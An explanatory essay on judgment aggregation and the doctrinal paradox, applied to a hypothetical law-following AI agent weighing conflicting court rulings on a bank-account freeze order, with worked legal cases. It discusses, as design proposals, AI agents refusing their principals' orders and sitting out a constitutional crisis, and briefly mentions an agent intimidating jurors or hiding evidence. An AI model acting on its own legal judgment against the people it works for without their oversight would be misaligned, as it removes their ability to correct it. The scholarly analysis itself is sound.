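# Judgment aggregation when several authorities rule on whether an order is lawful

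## How majorities can contradict themselves about the law

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to connected questions into one set of answers. The field grew out of a puzzle about courts with more than one judge. When a ruling legally depends on several conditions, the judges can find by majority vote that each condition is met and still vote by majority against the ruling. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Philosophers and social choice theorists (who study rules for collective decisions) usually work with a more general version, the discursive dilemma.

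The puzzle also arises when the judges sit in different courts and someone else has to combine their rulings into one answer. Suppose a government instructs an AI agent to freeze a group's bank accounts. The order is lawful if and only if a statute allows the freeze (A) and the government gave the group notice (B). Three courts have ruled on the order, and none can overrule the others. Court 1 finds that both conditions hold. Court 2 finds that a statute allows the freeze but that the group had no notice. Court 3 finds that the group had notice but that no statute allows the freeze.

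| | A: a statute allows the freeze | B: the group had notice | Is the order lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Court 2 | yes | no | no |
| Court 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

Each court accepts that the order needs both A and B to be lawful, and each draws the verdict that follows from its own findings, so none has made a mistake in logic. But an agent has to refuse the order if it follows the majority of verdicts, and carry it out if it follows the majority on A and on B.

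An *authority* is any court, branch or office whose ruling on the order might count, and authorities are *coordinate* when none of them can overrule another on the question. A and B are *premises*, legal questions whose answers help decide whether the order is lawful. The *conclusion* is the final answer on whether it is lawful. The *connection rule* is the legal test that settles the conclusion once the premises have answers. Here it is a *conjunctive test*, under which the order is lawful only if every premise holds. Under a *disjunctive test*, one premise is enough.

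The *agenda* is the full list of premises and conclusions that the authorities judge, and a *profile* is the table of all their answers. Each row of the table is one authority's *judgment set*, and an *aggregation function* is the procedure that turns all the rows into a collective one. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation*, count the agenda, the judgment set and the aggregation function as the theory's three central notions.

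Two such procedures matter most. The *conclusion-based rule* counts only the authorities' final verdicts, which gives "unlawful" for the freeze order. The *premise-based rule* takes a majority vote on each premise and then applies the connection rule to the results, which gives "lawful". A doctrinal paradox occurs when the two rules give opposite verdicts on the same profile.

Whether majorities contradict themselves depends on which authorities reject which premises. Let p be the share of authorities that accept premise A and q the share that accept premise B. At most (1 − p) + (1 − q) of them reject at least one premise, so at least p + q − 1 accept both. When p and q are both two thirds, this minimum is one third. In the freeze order case, exactly one third accept both, because the two dissents come from different courts. If Court 2 had rejected both premises and Court 3 neither, the tallies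 on A and B would still be 2 to 1, but two courts would hold the order lawful. The premise tallies alone therefore do not determine whether the majorities contradict themselves.

Large majorities can rule it out. When each of two premises wins more than three quarters of the authorities, the floor rises above one half and the two rules must agree. For k premises the safe level is 1 − 1/(2k), so each added condition makes agreement harder to guarantee. Five courts can accept each of three conditions by 4 to 1 and still hold the order unlawful by 3 to 2, if the three dissents come from three different courts. With three courts and two premises there are 64 possible profiles, and only six of them produce the clash. All six are the freeze order's table with the courts in a different order. (That is a count of patterns and gives no probability, since courts do not pick their answers at random.)

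### Why an AI agent could face several rulings

In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents that rigorously comply with a broad set of legal requirements and refuse illegal actions even when their principals, the people or bodies they work for, order them. They call such an agent a law-following AI and think the case for it is strongest where agents exercise government power. The agent needs a way to find out what the law requires. Its own reading might lead it to wildly unorthodox conclusions, so they find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. But the United States has many courts, and some rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach one. The president can also issue interpretations of law that bind that branch, a power usually delegated to the Justice Department.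 An agent under an order like the freeze could thus face three different views, from two district courts and an executive office.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single district judge might change the law for every such agent at once, and they suggest that a panel of randomly chosen district judges hear these disputes first. But a three-member panel, like the election-law panels they cite as a precedent, would be the smallest body in which the doctrinal paradox can occur. (Two judges form a majority only when they agree, so if majorities accept both A and B, both judges also agree on the verdict.) None of the ten questions on their research agenda concerns how an agent should combine conflicting rulings, so applying the theory of multi-judge courts to such an agent is an extrapolation.

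Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, points out that the three judges in the standard example need not be colleagues who vote together. Each might have decided alone, and a fourth judge might later try to reach a decision from their rulings. The fourth judge would then have to choose whether to use only their answers on the case or their answers on the issues as well. The agent with the freeze order faces the same choice.

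### Where the idea comes from

Two law professors at New York University, Kornhauser and Sager (1986), brought the problem into modern legal theory with *Unpacking the Court*. They complained that theories of adjudication treated judging as a solitary act, although appeals almost always go before a panel. They first distinguished two purposes of a group vote. A parent who lets three children vote between the cinema and miniature golf wants to know what the children prefer, which is preference aggregation. Three stewards at a horse race who vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another are trying to answer a question whose answer does not depend on their preferences, so if two of them disagree, at least one is wrong. This is judgment aggregation, and Kornhauser and Sager argued that courts do it too.

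If rulings on whether the freeze order is lawful are judgments in this sense, then the purpose of counting courts is to find out whether the order is lawful, rather than to give each court a fair share in the outcome. But two reasonable ways of counting the same rulings give opposite answers, even though the question is supposed to have a right answer.

Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article describes three judges with settled but different theories of free speech who rule on three laws: a ban on false advertising, a ban on leaflets in public places, and a ban on corporate participation in referendum campaigns. By majority, the court upholds the advertising ban and strikes down the other two, though none of the judges would have decided all three cases that way. Kornhauser and Sager did not think this made the court inconsistent, since it would decide each case the same way if the case came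 back. But such a court may lack coherence, meaning a small set of principles from which its decisions follow.

An example near the end of the article is closer to the freeze order. A defendant appeals his conviction on two grounds, a coerced confession and improper jury selection, either of which is enough for reversal. One judge accepts only the confession ground, another accepts only the jury ground, and the third accepts neither. Each ground loses by 2 to 1, so a vote issue by issue upholds the conviction, although two of the three judges think the trial was defective and would reverse if they sat alone. The test is disjunctive, and the case is a mirror image of the freeze order because a majority rejects each premise but a majority also supports the conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager called the result "paradoxical" and thought it unfair to the defendant, but added that agreement on the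 grounds for reversal may help courts treat similar cases alike.

Mongin denies that the doctrinal paradox appears in the 1986 article. He dates its first appearance to an article that Kornhauser wrote alone in 1992 and its central role to a joint article of 1993. He has a point about the name and the formal definition, but the criminal appeal in the 1986 article counts against him on substance. Two ways of counting the same panel's votes give opposite results in that case, and the authors themselves find this paradoxical.

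*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager 1993) gives the standard statement of the problem. A court can count its judges' votes on the outcome, or it can count their votes on each issue and combine the results, and the two methods can give different answers. The usual example is now a suit for breach of contract, in which the defendant owes damages if and only if the contract was valid and he broke it. One judge finds both, one finds a valid contract but no breach, and one finds a breach but no valid contract. The votes follow the same pattern as in the freeze order. When Kornhauser and Sager (2004) set out the same case as a table in *The Many as One*, they entered both "Y" and "N" in the cell for the court's collective view of liability. Mongin notes that real contract law is more complicated than this example, and that the real cases Kornhauser and Sager studied are too intricate to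 make the conflict striking.

Others may have seen the problem long before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the French mathematician Poisson seems to have pointed out structurally similar problems in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Vacca noted them in 1921. The claim about Poisson calls for some caution because the encyclopedia, which takes it from work by Elster in 2013, hedges it and describes only a similar structure, not the same paradox. Vacca has the better claim to priority, since Spector, who drew attention to him, found the doctrinal paradox itself in Vacca's work. Neither man appears to have influenced the start of the later literature, since the 1986 article cites Condorcet on voting but neither Poisson nor Vacca.

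In 2001, Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* extended the problem beyond courts. Pettit asked what deliberative democracy, the ideal that groups should decide by reasoning together, recommends when everyone agrees that certain premises determine a conclusion. The members could debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or they could vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. He had in mind review panels, economic regulators and clubs, and to some degree political parties, unions and churches. In 2002 he and Christian List developed a formal theory of the problem and proved that no voting rule meeting a short list of requirements can avoid it.

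### Two problems that often share a name

Mongin argues that the "doctrinal paradox" and the "discursive dilemma" are different problems, although many authors use the terms interchangeably. His reasons matter for anyone building a procedure.

The doctrinal paradox is a clash between two methods, counting the judges' verdicts and counting their votes issue by issue. Stating it requires marking some questions as premises and another as the conclusion. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explains that the clash is a paradox because each method has something in its favor. Counting verdicts respects the judges' final views of the case, while counting issue by issue gives the court a rationale for its ruling. Ideally the two methods would always agree, as they do for a single judge. List and Pettit call the principles behind them "individual responsiveness" (the group's verdict should answer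 to its members' verdicts) and "collective rationality" (the group's verdict should follow from the group's reasons).

The discursive dilemma arises under a single method, majority voting on each proposition. In Mongin's reconstruction, List and Pettit put the connection rule itself on the agenda, so that the court votes on it too. For the freeze order, this adds a fourth column, "the order is lawful if and only if A and B", in which all three courts answer yes. The majority then accepts A, B and the rule but denies that the order is lawful, and these four positions cannot all be correct. The fourth column places the contradiction within the majority's own answers, whereas "yes, yes, no" in the first three columns is contradictory only when combined with the law. All four propositions have the same standing, and none needs to be labelled a "premise" or "conclusion".

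This reconstruction made the problem tractable for logicians, and most later theory builds on it. But Mongin thinks it passed over some things that matter in law. It assumes that a formula of elementary logic can express a legal doctrine, just as it can express a finding about a contract. It also assumes that judges settle the doctrine by the same kind of vote as the findings. Both assumptions treat a doctrine as a statement that is true or false, when it might be better to think of it as a command or a rule. He suspects that Kornhauser and Sager's doubts about the formal theory, which they never fully spelled out, come from some of these assumptions.

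If the two-part test for the freeze order is settled law, the agent needs only three columns, and its problem is choosing between two counts. If the courts may disagree about the test, it needs the fourth column too. Suppose Court 2 had held that a statute alone is enough, and so upheld the order despite the missing notice. Majorities would then accept A, B and the lawfulness of the order, and would still accept the two-part test by 2 to 1. There would be no contradiction, and both counts would give "lawful". Court 2's view of the test would have reversed the majority verdict without changing any finding on the premises, and an agent that recorded only findings and verdicts could not tell why.

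An older problem, the voting cycle that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785, underlies both of these. Kornhauser and Sager give a judicial version of it, taken from Judge Frank Easterbrook's argument that courts with several members are bound to be inconsistent. Three judges rank three rationales for a decision, X, Y and Z. The first judge's ranking is X, Z, Y, the second's is Y, X, Z, and the third's is Z, Y, X. If the court votes on two rationales at a time, Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z, each by 2 to 1, so every rationale loses to another.

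As Mongin reads him, Condorcet treated each ranking as a set of accepted propositions of the form "Y is preferable to X", and he described the majority's propositions as an "inconsistent system". On this reading, the cycle has the form of a discursive dilemma, because the majority's propositions are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The requirement that preferences form an order (if Z is better than Y and Y better than X, then Z is better than X) plays the same role as the connection rule in the freeze order. The cycle is less like the doctrinal paradox, since it contains no premises or conclusion and suggests no solution. The doctrinal paradox comes with two candidate solutions, which are the two methods whose disagreement defines it.

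Kornhauser and Sager also doubted that cycles are much of a threat to courts. A judge has to name the outcome she thinks correct, but she doesn't have to rank the outcomes she thinks wrong. If an agent asks each court only whether the order is lawful, no cycle can arise, because there are only two possible answers. The majority's findings can still contradict its verdict, even when every court reasons perfectly from its own findings.

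## Whose rulings enter the count

The agent has reason to count rulings only when no court can overrule another, as was true of the three courts in the freeze order case. Suppose instead that two regional appeals courts have held the freeze lawful and the country's supreme court has held it unlawful. The tally is 2 to 1 in favor of the order, but the order is unlawful because the supreme court's ruling replaces the other two. The number of judges on each side doesn't matter either. *Five to Four* (Waldron 2014), an essay on why courts decide by bare majority, quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a 5–4 Supreme Court decision might overrule the unanimous decisions of many more judges on lower courts.

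### When one ruling controls

A ruling is *controlling* if it settles the question for the agent no matter how many other authorities disagree. The supreme court's ruling controls because of the court's rank. A lower court's ruling can also control if it binds the agent's principal. Suppose one trial court has ordered the government not to carry out the freeze, and two trial courts elsewhere have rejected other people's challenges to it. The government is a party to the first case and has to obey that court's order until the court lifts it or a higher court reverses it. The two favorable rulings do not release the government from the order, so they do not release an agent acting for it.

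A designer has to identify the principal before sorting rulings into those that bind and those that only inform. O'Keefe and colleagues assume for simplicity that one human instructs the agent. In government, the principal might be an official, an agency or the whole executive branch, and a court order against one agency may not bind another.

A controlling ruling can also cover only part of the agenda. Suppose the supreme court has held that a statute allows freezes of this kind but has not considered notice. Premise A is then settled, and the agent should stop counting votes on it. Court 3 found that the group had notice and held the order unlawful only because it thought no statute allowed the freeze. Two of the three courts therefore support the order on notice, the only open question, and the paradox disappears. An agent that kept counting the original verdicts would still get "unlawful"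 by 2 to 1, even though one of those two verdicts rests only on a ground the supreme court has rejected.

The regional federal appeals courts in the United States are the standard example of coordinate authorities. Each court's decisions bind the trial courts in its own region but no court in any other region, so two appeals courts can give opposite answers to the same legal question until the Supreme Court rules. Vermeule (2003), in *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It*, describes hundreds of appellate judges on more than a dozen courts, who sometimes disagree strongly. He also cites a study of the years 1947 to 1976, which found that the Supreme Court declined to hear more than half of the cases involving a conflict between appeals courts or with its own precedents. The figures are old, and Vermeule adds that how much the unresolved conflicts matter is a separate question. Still, an agent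 cannot assume that a split will be resolved before the agent has to act.

Courts of equal rank may not have equal authority for the agent. If all the accounts are in one region and the group would have to bring its challenge there, the rulings of that region's appeals court are binding and those of the other courts are at most persuasive. Counting rulings is an option only when the order applies in several regions or the court that would hear the challenge has not yet ruled.

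### Whether the executive has a vote

The freeze order may come with an opinion from the executive branch's own lawyers that it is lawful. Whether that opinion belongs in the count depends on an old constitutional dispute. Under *judicial supremacy*, the courts have the final say on what the law means, and the other branches must accept their reading. The classic statement is from *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), where the Supreme Court called it "the province and duty of the judicial department to say what the law is". O'Keefe and colleagues describe this view as widely but not universally accepted in American legal culture, and think conscientious people should give judicial interpretations special respect even when no judgment binds them. Supporters of *departmentalism*, a rival family of theories, deny that the courts are supreme in interpreting the law and hold that each branch may interpret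 it for itself.

Suppose two trial courts have split 1–1 on whether an order is lawful, and the executive's lawyers say it is. A judicial supremacist counts only the courts and gets a tie. A strong departmentalist holds that the executive may interpret the law for itself when it acts, and that its interpretation controls within the executive branch. An agent working for the executive should then follow that interpretation even if both courts had rejected it. Neither theory supports giving courts and executive offices one vote each, which would produce a 2–1 majority for "lawful". That tally needs a different justification, namely that each opinion is evidence about a question that no authority has yet settled for the agent.

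Whether a law survives can depend on whose votes are counted. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court struck down a provision of a campaign finance law by 5 to 4. Waldron compares this with the votes that enacted the law, 240 to 189 in the House of Representatives and 60 to 40 in the Senate. If all the votes were pooled, the provision would survive by 304 to 234, and if each body had one vote, it would survive by 2 to 1. American law counts only the votes of the nine justices, so the provision fell. The comparison is rough, because members of Congress were voting on whether to pass a bill, and a member can dislike a bill that she thinks is constitutional. Waldron concludes that judicial review keeps majority voting but changes whose votes count.

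The dispute also affects how an agent inside the executive branch should act. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question whether a law requiring the branch's AI agents to follow the law would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for the branch, since such agents would sometimes refuse to act on the president's reading. If so, the executive's opinion is close to controlling for its own agents. Otherwise, it is one view among several, and the agent still has to decide how much weight to give it.

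There is a strong reason to give no vote to the office that issued the order. By issuing it, the office has already committed itself to the view that the order is lawful. If it would answer "lawful" whatever the law was, its answer carries no information, but its vote still affects the result. When two courts and the issuer decide by simple majority, the order then fails only if both courts reject it. An issuer free to add friendly offices to the list could outvote any number of courts. And since a law-following agent exists partly to refuse illegal orders from its principal, it makes little sense to let the principal vote on whether its own order is illegal.

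The reply is that executive lawyers often know more than judges. They work with the same statutes every day and answer questions that may never reach a court. Ferejohn (2010) discusses books by constitutional scholars, including Sunstein and Vermeule, who think courts should sometimes defer to other branches, partly because those branches are likely to be better informed than one or a few judges. The scholars call these "many-minds" arguments but differ greatly on when deference is due. A legislature of several hundred members may pool a lot of information, but these arguments give less support to a legal opinion written by a handful of government lawyers.

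Another argument for the executive is uniformity. Vermeule summarizes the legal scholar Peter Strauss's defense of *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that told courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute. Strauss argued that regional courts would predictably read national statutes differently and that the Supreme Court could not resolve every conflict, whereas a national agency could give one reading for the whole country. This is a reason to have one answer, whether or not it is the right one. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so an agent can no longer expect courts to defer to an agency in this way.

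The executive's expertise gives the agent a reason to read its opinion closely, especially on a premise such as whether the government sent notice, where officials may hold the records. But the agent can use the records and the reasoning without giving the office a vote on the verdict. An opinion deserves more weight if its authors are independent of the issuer and have a history of telling officials no.

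### Courts or judges

Once the agent has a list of coordinate courts, it still has to decide what counts as one vote. Suppose three courts, each with three judges, have ruled on the freeze.

| | Judges who say lawful | Judges who say unlawful | The court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | 1 | 2 | unlawful |
| Court 2 | 1 | 2 | unlawful |
| Court 3 | 3 | 0 | lawful |
| Total | 5 | 4 | unlawful, 2 to 1 |

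The courts hold the freeze unlawful by 2 to 1, while the judges think it lawful by 5 to 4. The side with fewer judges wins the count of courts because it wins two courts by 2 to 1 and loses the third by 3 to 0, much as a US presidential candidate can win the electoral college with fewer popular votes than the opponent. The gap can be larger when there are more courts. With thirteen courts of three judges each, a side can win seven courts by 2 to 1 with the support of only 14 of the 39 judges.

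This problem can arise even when everyone answers a single yes-or-no question, with no premises involved, so it differs from the doctrinal paradox. An agent can face both problems at once, and a court whose judges also disagree about their reasons adds to the difficulty.

Legal practice favors counting courts rather than judges. A dissenting judge's vote has no legal force, and the ruling in Court 1 binds the same people at 2 to 1 as at 3 to 0. Counting judges would also give extra weight to courts that sat in larger panels. Vermeule notes that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit can rehear a case before a panel of eleven. If all eleven found the freeze lawful and three other courts, with three judges each, unanimously found it unlawful, the judges would favor the freeze by 11 to 9, although three of the four courts had rejected it.

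But if the agent counts to find out what the law is, the dissents are useful information. Waldron allows that when four experts out of five agree, it is reasonable to suspect that the fifth is mistaken, but he doubts that this reasoning holds when the split is 5 to 4. By the same reasoning, Court 3's unanimous ruling is better evidence than either of the 2–1 rulings, and that difference is lost if the agent counts only courts. It does not follow that three judges on one panel are worth three separate votes, because they heard the same arguments, discussed the case together and may have made the same mistake.

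Whether to count courts or judges depends on what the count is for. Courts are the right unit for working out which legal acts are in force and whom they bind. To judge which view of the law is more likely to be correct, the agent should also look at the vote margins. When the count of courts and the count of judges favor opposite views, as they do in the table, the agent should treat the evidence as close to even.

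In his article, Vermeule warns against skipping this step. He accuses theorists of legal interpretation of treating the judiciary as one person, which leads them into two errors. The *fallacy of composition* is to assume that what holds for each member of a group also holds for the group. For example, each member of a jury may have a firm view of the defendant's guilt while the jury as a whole has none, because its members disagree. The *fallacy of division* is the reverse, such as inferring that each soldier is strong because the army is. Vermeule is criticizing advice to judges about how to read statutes, but his warning also applies to the freeze order. Each of the three courts has a view, but "the judiciary" may not have one for the agent to discover.

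Vermeule argues that even a supreme court does not give the court system a single mind. He calls the picture of a centralized hierarchy "fantastic" because the supreme court has several members whose alliances and methods change over time, and lower courts do not always obey it. He cites the foot-dragging of federal trial courts after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. The example also shows why an agent has to look for a controlling ruling before counting rulings. An agent that treated those trial courts' rulings as votes would have given weight to resistance against a decision that bound them all.

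### Whether law is something to count

A lawyer might object to counting rulings at all. If two courts misread a statute and a third reads it correctly, the 2 to 1 majority doesn't change what the statute means. Judges justify their rulings with texts, precedents and arguments, and an agent that counts rulings seems to ignore all of these.

Waldron finds no decisive argument for counting votes, even within a single court. Majority voting is quick and decisive, but so is tossing a coin. A majority may indicate which view is better, but only weakly when it is narrow. The best argument for majority voting in elections is fairness, since each citizen has a stake in the result and a right to equal respect. Judges do not vote to protect their own stake in a case, so Waldron thinks the case for counting their votes equally is much weaker.

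The objection has even more force against an agent that counts across courts. Within a court, an established practice gives the majority's decision legal effect, even if the practice is hard to defend in theory. No comparable practice gives legal effect to the view of two coordinate courts out of three. Someone who says that the freeze is unlawful because the regional courts favor that view by 2 to 1 has reported how the courts split but has not yet stated the law. The fairness argument also does not apply, since the agent is not counting courts to give each a fair share in the outcome.

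The remaining idea is that rulings are evidence. In *The Votes of Other Judges*, Posner and Vermeule (2016) contrast two ways a judge on a court with several members might vote. She might rely only on the legal sources and the lawyers' arguments, as if she were alone, or she might also consider how her colleagues voted, since they studied the same materials. In an earlier sketch of the idea, Posner and Vermeule start with a judge who has read the statute and the briefs and reached a preliminary view, with confidence that might be 0.99 or only 0.6.

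A calculation shows why the starting level matters. Suppose an agent puts the probability that the freeze is unlawful at 0.6, and then learns that two courts have held it lawful. If each court is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the agent's probability that the freeze is unlawful should fall to about 0.22. An agent that had started at 0.99 should still be about 95 percent sure. Rulings used in this way do not replace legal reasoning. They matter most when the agent's own reading of the law leaves it unsure. (Courts often rely on one another's opinions, so the assumption of independent errors is generous to the courts.)

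Critics have questioned how widely the idea applies. *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, suggests that a judge should take account of other judges' votes only when those judges share relevant parts of her approach to interpretation. A *textualist*, who prioritizes the ordinary meaning of a law's words, may learn little from the vote of a *purposivist*, who prioritizes what the law was meant to achieve. A later post on the blog, *New paper on judicial methodology and disagreement*, reports that Posner and Vermeule came to defend a presumption that judges should consider one another's votes. Under that presumption, many provisions count as ambiguous when judges disagree about them, even if each judge thinks the meaning is clear.

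The blog's restriction makes sense for a judge who already has a method, but it is riskier for an AI agent, whose designer chooses its method. A designer who built a textualist agent and told it to discount purposivist courts would have decided whose rulings count without drawing up a list of authorities, and few people outside the company would notice.

The agent can avoid this problem if it uses rulings to predict what the controlling court would hold. When state decisions do not settle a question of state law, a US federal court makes an "*Erie* guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this as a model for law-following agents and add a constraint. A federal court may not base its guess on the fact that a swing justice is easy to bribe, and an agent likewise should not count on intimidating jurors, hiding evidence or persuading the president to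 pardon it. Under this approach, the agent weights each ruling by how much it helps predict the controlling court's decision, so the weights can be unequal. It weights a purposivist court's ruling in the same way, whatever interpretive method the agent itself uses.

When a question never reaches a court, there is no court decision to predict and there are few rulings to count, so the executive's opinion may be the only one available.

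### Acting before the law is settled

An article by O'Keefe and colleagues argues that law is a better constraint on AI agents than ethics partly because law, unlike ethics, has established processes for resolving disputes about its meaning. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) repeats the point. The workshop brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025, and three of its four organizers also co-wrote the article.

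The claim is true of the legal system over time, but it is less helpful to an agent that must act now, when the supreme court may rule next year or never. Coordinate courts conflict precisely when the process for settling the question is unfinished. The proceedings raise the possibility that agents might predict "what some court(s) will do", but do not specify which court. The participants also asked whether an agent should be a textualist or a purposivist, and they reached no consensus on the field's main questions. The proceedings contain no method for combining conflicting rulings.

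Judges often deliberately leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions, which limits the opinions' value as data. An agent can still count the verdicts, but if it wants to know what each court held on A and on B, it may not find a complete answer in the text.

The designer also has to choose what the agent does by default until there is a controlling ruling. The threshold can be higher than a bare majority. Waldron reports that Nebraska's constitution requires five of the state supreme court's seven judges to agree before the court can strike down a statute, which builds in a presumption that statutes are valid. A designer could give government orders a similar presumption, or could reverse it and require strong judicial support before the agent acts. O'Keefe and colleagues reject the most cautious version of that requirement because they think a law-following agent should sometimes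 take an action that may turn out to be illegal, but they do not say how much risk is acceptable when courts disagree.

The agent could also stay out of the dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) that military AI systems in a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis could follow their best interpretation of the law or sit the crisis out and leave it to the human military. With the freeze order, however, staying out still favors one side. If the accounts are still open, an agent that does nothing in effect sides with the courts that held the freeze unlawful. If they are already frozen and the group asks for its money back, doing nothing keeps the freeze in place.

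## What a divided court has held

In the freeze order case, each of the three courts gave one answer to each question. Real rulings are often harder to read, because most appeals courts have several judges, who can agree that an order is unlawful without agreeing why. A court's row in the agent's table may then stand for another table, with a row for each judge. The agent has to work out what, if anything, that court decided about A and about B before comparing it with other courts.

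Judges on American appeals courts normally vote on the result, meaning which side should win, and explain their reasons in written opinions. A judge who agrees with the result but not with all the reasons can write a *concurrence*, and one who would have decided the case the other way can write a *dissent*. Lawyers call a ruling a *plurality decision* when a majority supports the result but no set of reasons has majority support. *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Friedman and Weymark, 2021) points out that the justices do not vote separately on the issues that lead to the result. A reader has to work out the count on each issue from who wrote or joined which part of which opinion.

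### Results that the reasons do not support

In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law although a majority of the court rejected each argument for it. The Constitution lets federal courts hear suits between citizens of different states. In 1940, Congress extended this power to suits between citizens of a state and citizens of the District of Columbia, which is not a state. A company from the District had used this law to sue a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland.

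The court could uphold the law on either of two grounds. One was that the District counts as a "State" in the constitutional clause about such suits. The other was that Congress's separate power to govern the District allowed it to open the federal courts to these suits.

| | Does the District count as a "State"? | Is the power to govern the District enough? | Is the law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
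| Jackson, Black, Burton | no | yes | yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | yes | no | yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| Majority | no, 7 to 2 | no, 6 to 3 | yes, 5 to 4 |

Either argument would have been enough to uphold the law, so the test was disjunctive, as in Kornhauser and Sager's example of the criminal appeal. The law survived because the Court counted votes on the result. *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010) had a similar structure. Four justices applied the right to bear arms to the states through one clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, a fifth used a different clause, and neither argument had a majority.

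*Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) is an exception, because one justice voted against the result that his own findings supported. A jury had convicted Oreste Fulminante of murdering his stepdaughter. Arizona's supreme court held that his confession was coerced and ordered a new trial without it. The U.S. Supreme Court then faced three questions. The first was whether the confession was coerced. The second was whether courts may ever excuse the use of a coerced confession as *harmless error*, a mistake that made no difference to the verdict. The third, which arose only if they may, was whether the error was harmless in this case.

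| | Was the confession coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Was it harmless here? | Do these answers support a new trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no answer | no |
| Majority | yes, 5 to 4 | yes, 5 to 4 | no, 5 to 3 | no, 5 to 4 |

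If each justice had voted on his or her own findings, the conviction would have stood by 5 to 4. But the majority findings on the three questions implied a new trial, since the confession was coerced and its use was not harmless. Justice Kennedy did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding on that point to give the Arizona court a clear instruction, and he voted for a new trial. The Supreme Court therefore affirmed the Arizona ruling by 5 to 4.

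An agent needs separate entries for what a judge found and how the judge voted. If it inferred Kennedy's findings from his vote, it would wrongly record a 6 to 3 majority finding that the confession was coerced. It would also be wrong to infer his vote from his findings, because it would then conclude that Fulminante lost.

### What a plurality decision settles for later cases

The parties need only the result, but later courts need to know what rule the decision created. American courts follow *Marks v. United States* (1977). When no set of reasons has a majority, the *holding* (the part of the decision that binds later courts) is the position of the justices who supported the result on the "narrowest grounds".

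*Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton 2025) illustrates the rule with an invented case. A hospital in a populous area sues the government for more funding. Four judges read the statute as requiring more money for hospitals in populous areas, two read it as requiring more money for all hospitals, and three think it requires no increase. The hospital wins by 6 to 3. The two judges who think all hospitals must get more money also think hospitals in populous areas must get it, so six judges support the narrower rule even though only four signed the opinion that states it. The decision leaves open whether other hospitals must get more money.

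The rule works here because one position is contained in the other. In *Tidewater*, which the Court decided long before *Marks*, neither argument contains the other, and the five justices who voted for the result had no reason in common. The freeze order has the same difficulty. If the three courts that ruled on it were three judges on one panel, two of them would hold the order unlawful, one for lack of notice and one for lack of a statute. Neither ground is narrower, so the decision would determine whether this order stands but leave both legal questions open. Friedman and Weymark note more generally that the narrowest grounds may be unclear when a precedent contains a doctrinal paradox.

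American courts conventionally look for precedent only in the opinions that support the outcome. Rich and Knowlton contrast Ryan Williams, who thinks a precedent can draw only on those opinions, with Nina Varsava, who would also let a principle bind when some members of the majority behind it dissented from the outcome. Canadian courts have given less guidance, and lawyers there seem to follow a practice close to Varsava's. If a dissenter and judges on the winning side together make a majority on an issue, their shared view can become precedent.

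One of the Canadian examples, *R. v. Tutton* (1989), is poor evidence that a majority made up of judges on both sides of the result binds anyone, because the court had no majority. Three of the nine judges who heard the case took no part in the judgment, and the other six split evenly. Canadian courts still cite the case, and law schools still teach it, for what it says about when carelessness is a crime, which is good evidence that lawyers learn from opinions without a majority.

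Suppose three judges voted as in the freeze order table. The court would strike down the order, even though two judges accepted that a statute allows such freezes and two accepted that the group had notice. An agent that followed the Canadian practice would record both premises as accepted, while one that followed *Marks* would record both as undecided.

Some courts abroad publish less, and others ask their judges to vote on more than the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment with no dissents, so outsiders cannot tell whether its judges faced a paradox. The French Constitutional Council releases the full minutes of its deliberations after 25 years, and Mongin and Ferey found doctrinal paradoxes in them. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, votes on each numbered paragraph of its conclusions and names the judges on each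 side.

Even a published vote on a single paragraph can fail to show what most of the judges accepted. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice split 7 to 7 on a paragraph that declared the use of such weapons generally unlawful but left open whether a state could use them when its survival was at stake. The court's president broke the tie in favor. Three of the seven judges who voted no did so because they thought the weapons unlawful in every case, so at least ten of the fourteen judges accepted the first point. When judges vote on a compound statement, the agent has to read their opinions to find out which part they rejected.

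### Disagreements about precedent

A precedent can add premises to a case, because before a court follows it, the court has to decide whether it is good law and whether it applies to the new facts. If majorities answer yes to both questions but a majority still refuses to follow the precedent, the result is what the legal scholar David Cohen called a *precedent-based voting paradox*. The two questions are the premises of a conjunctive test, like the one for the freeze order.

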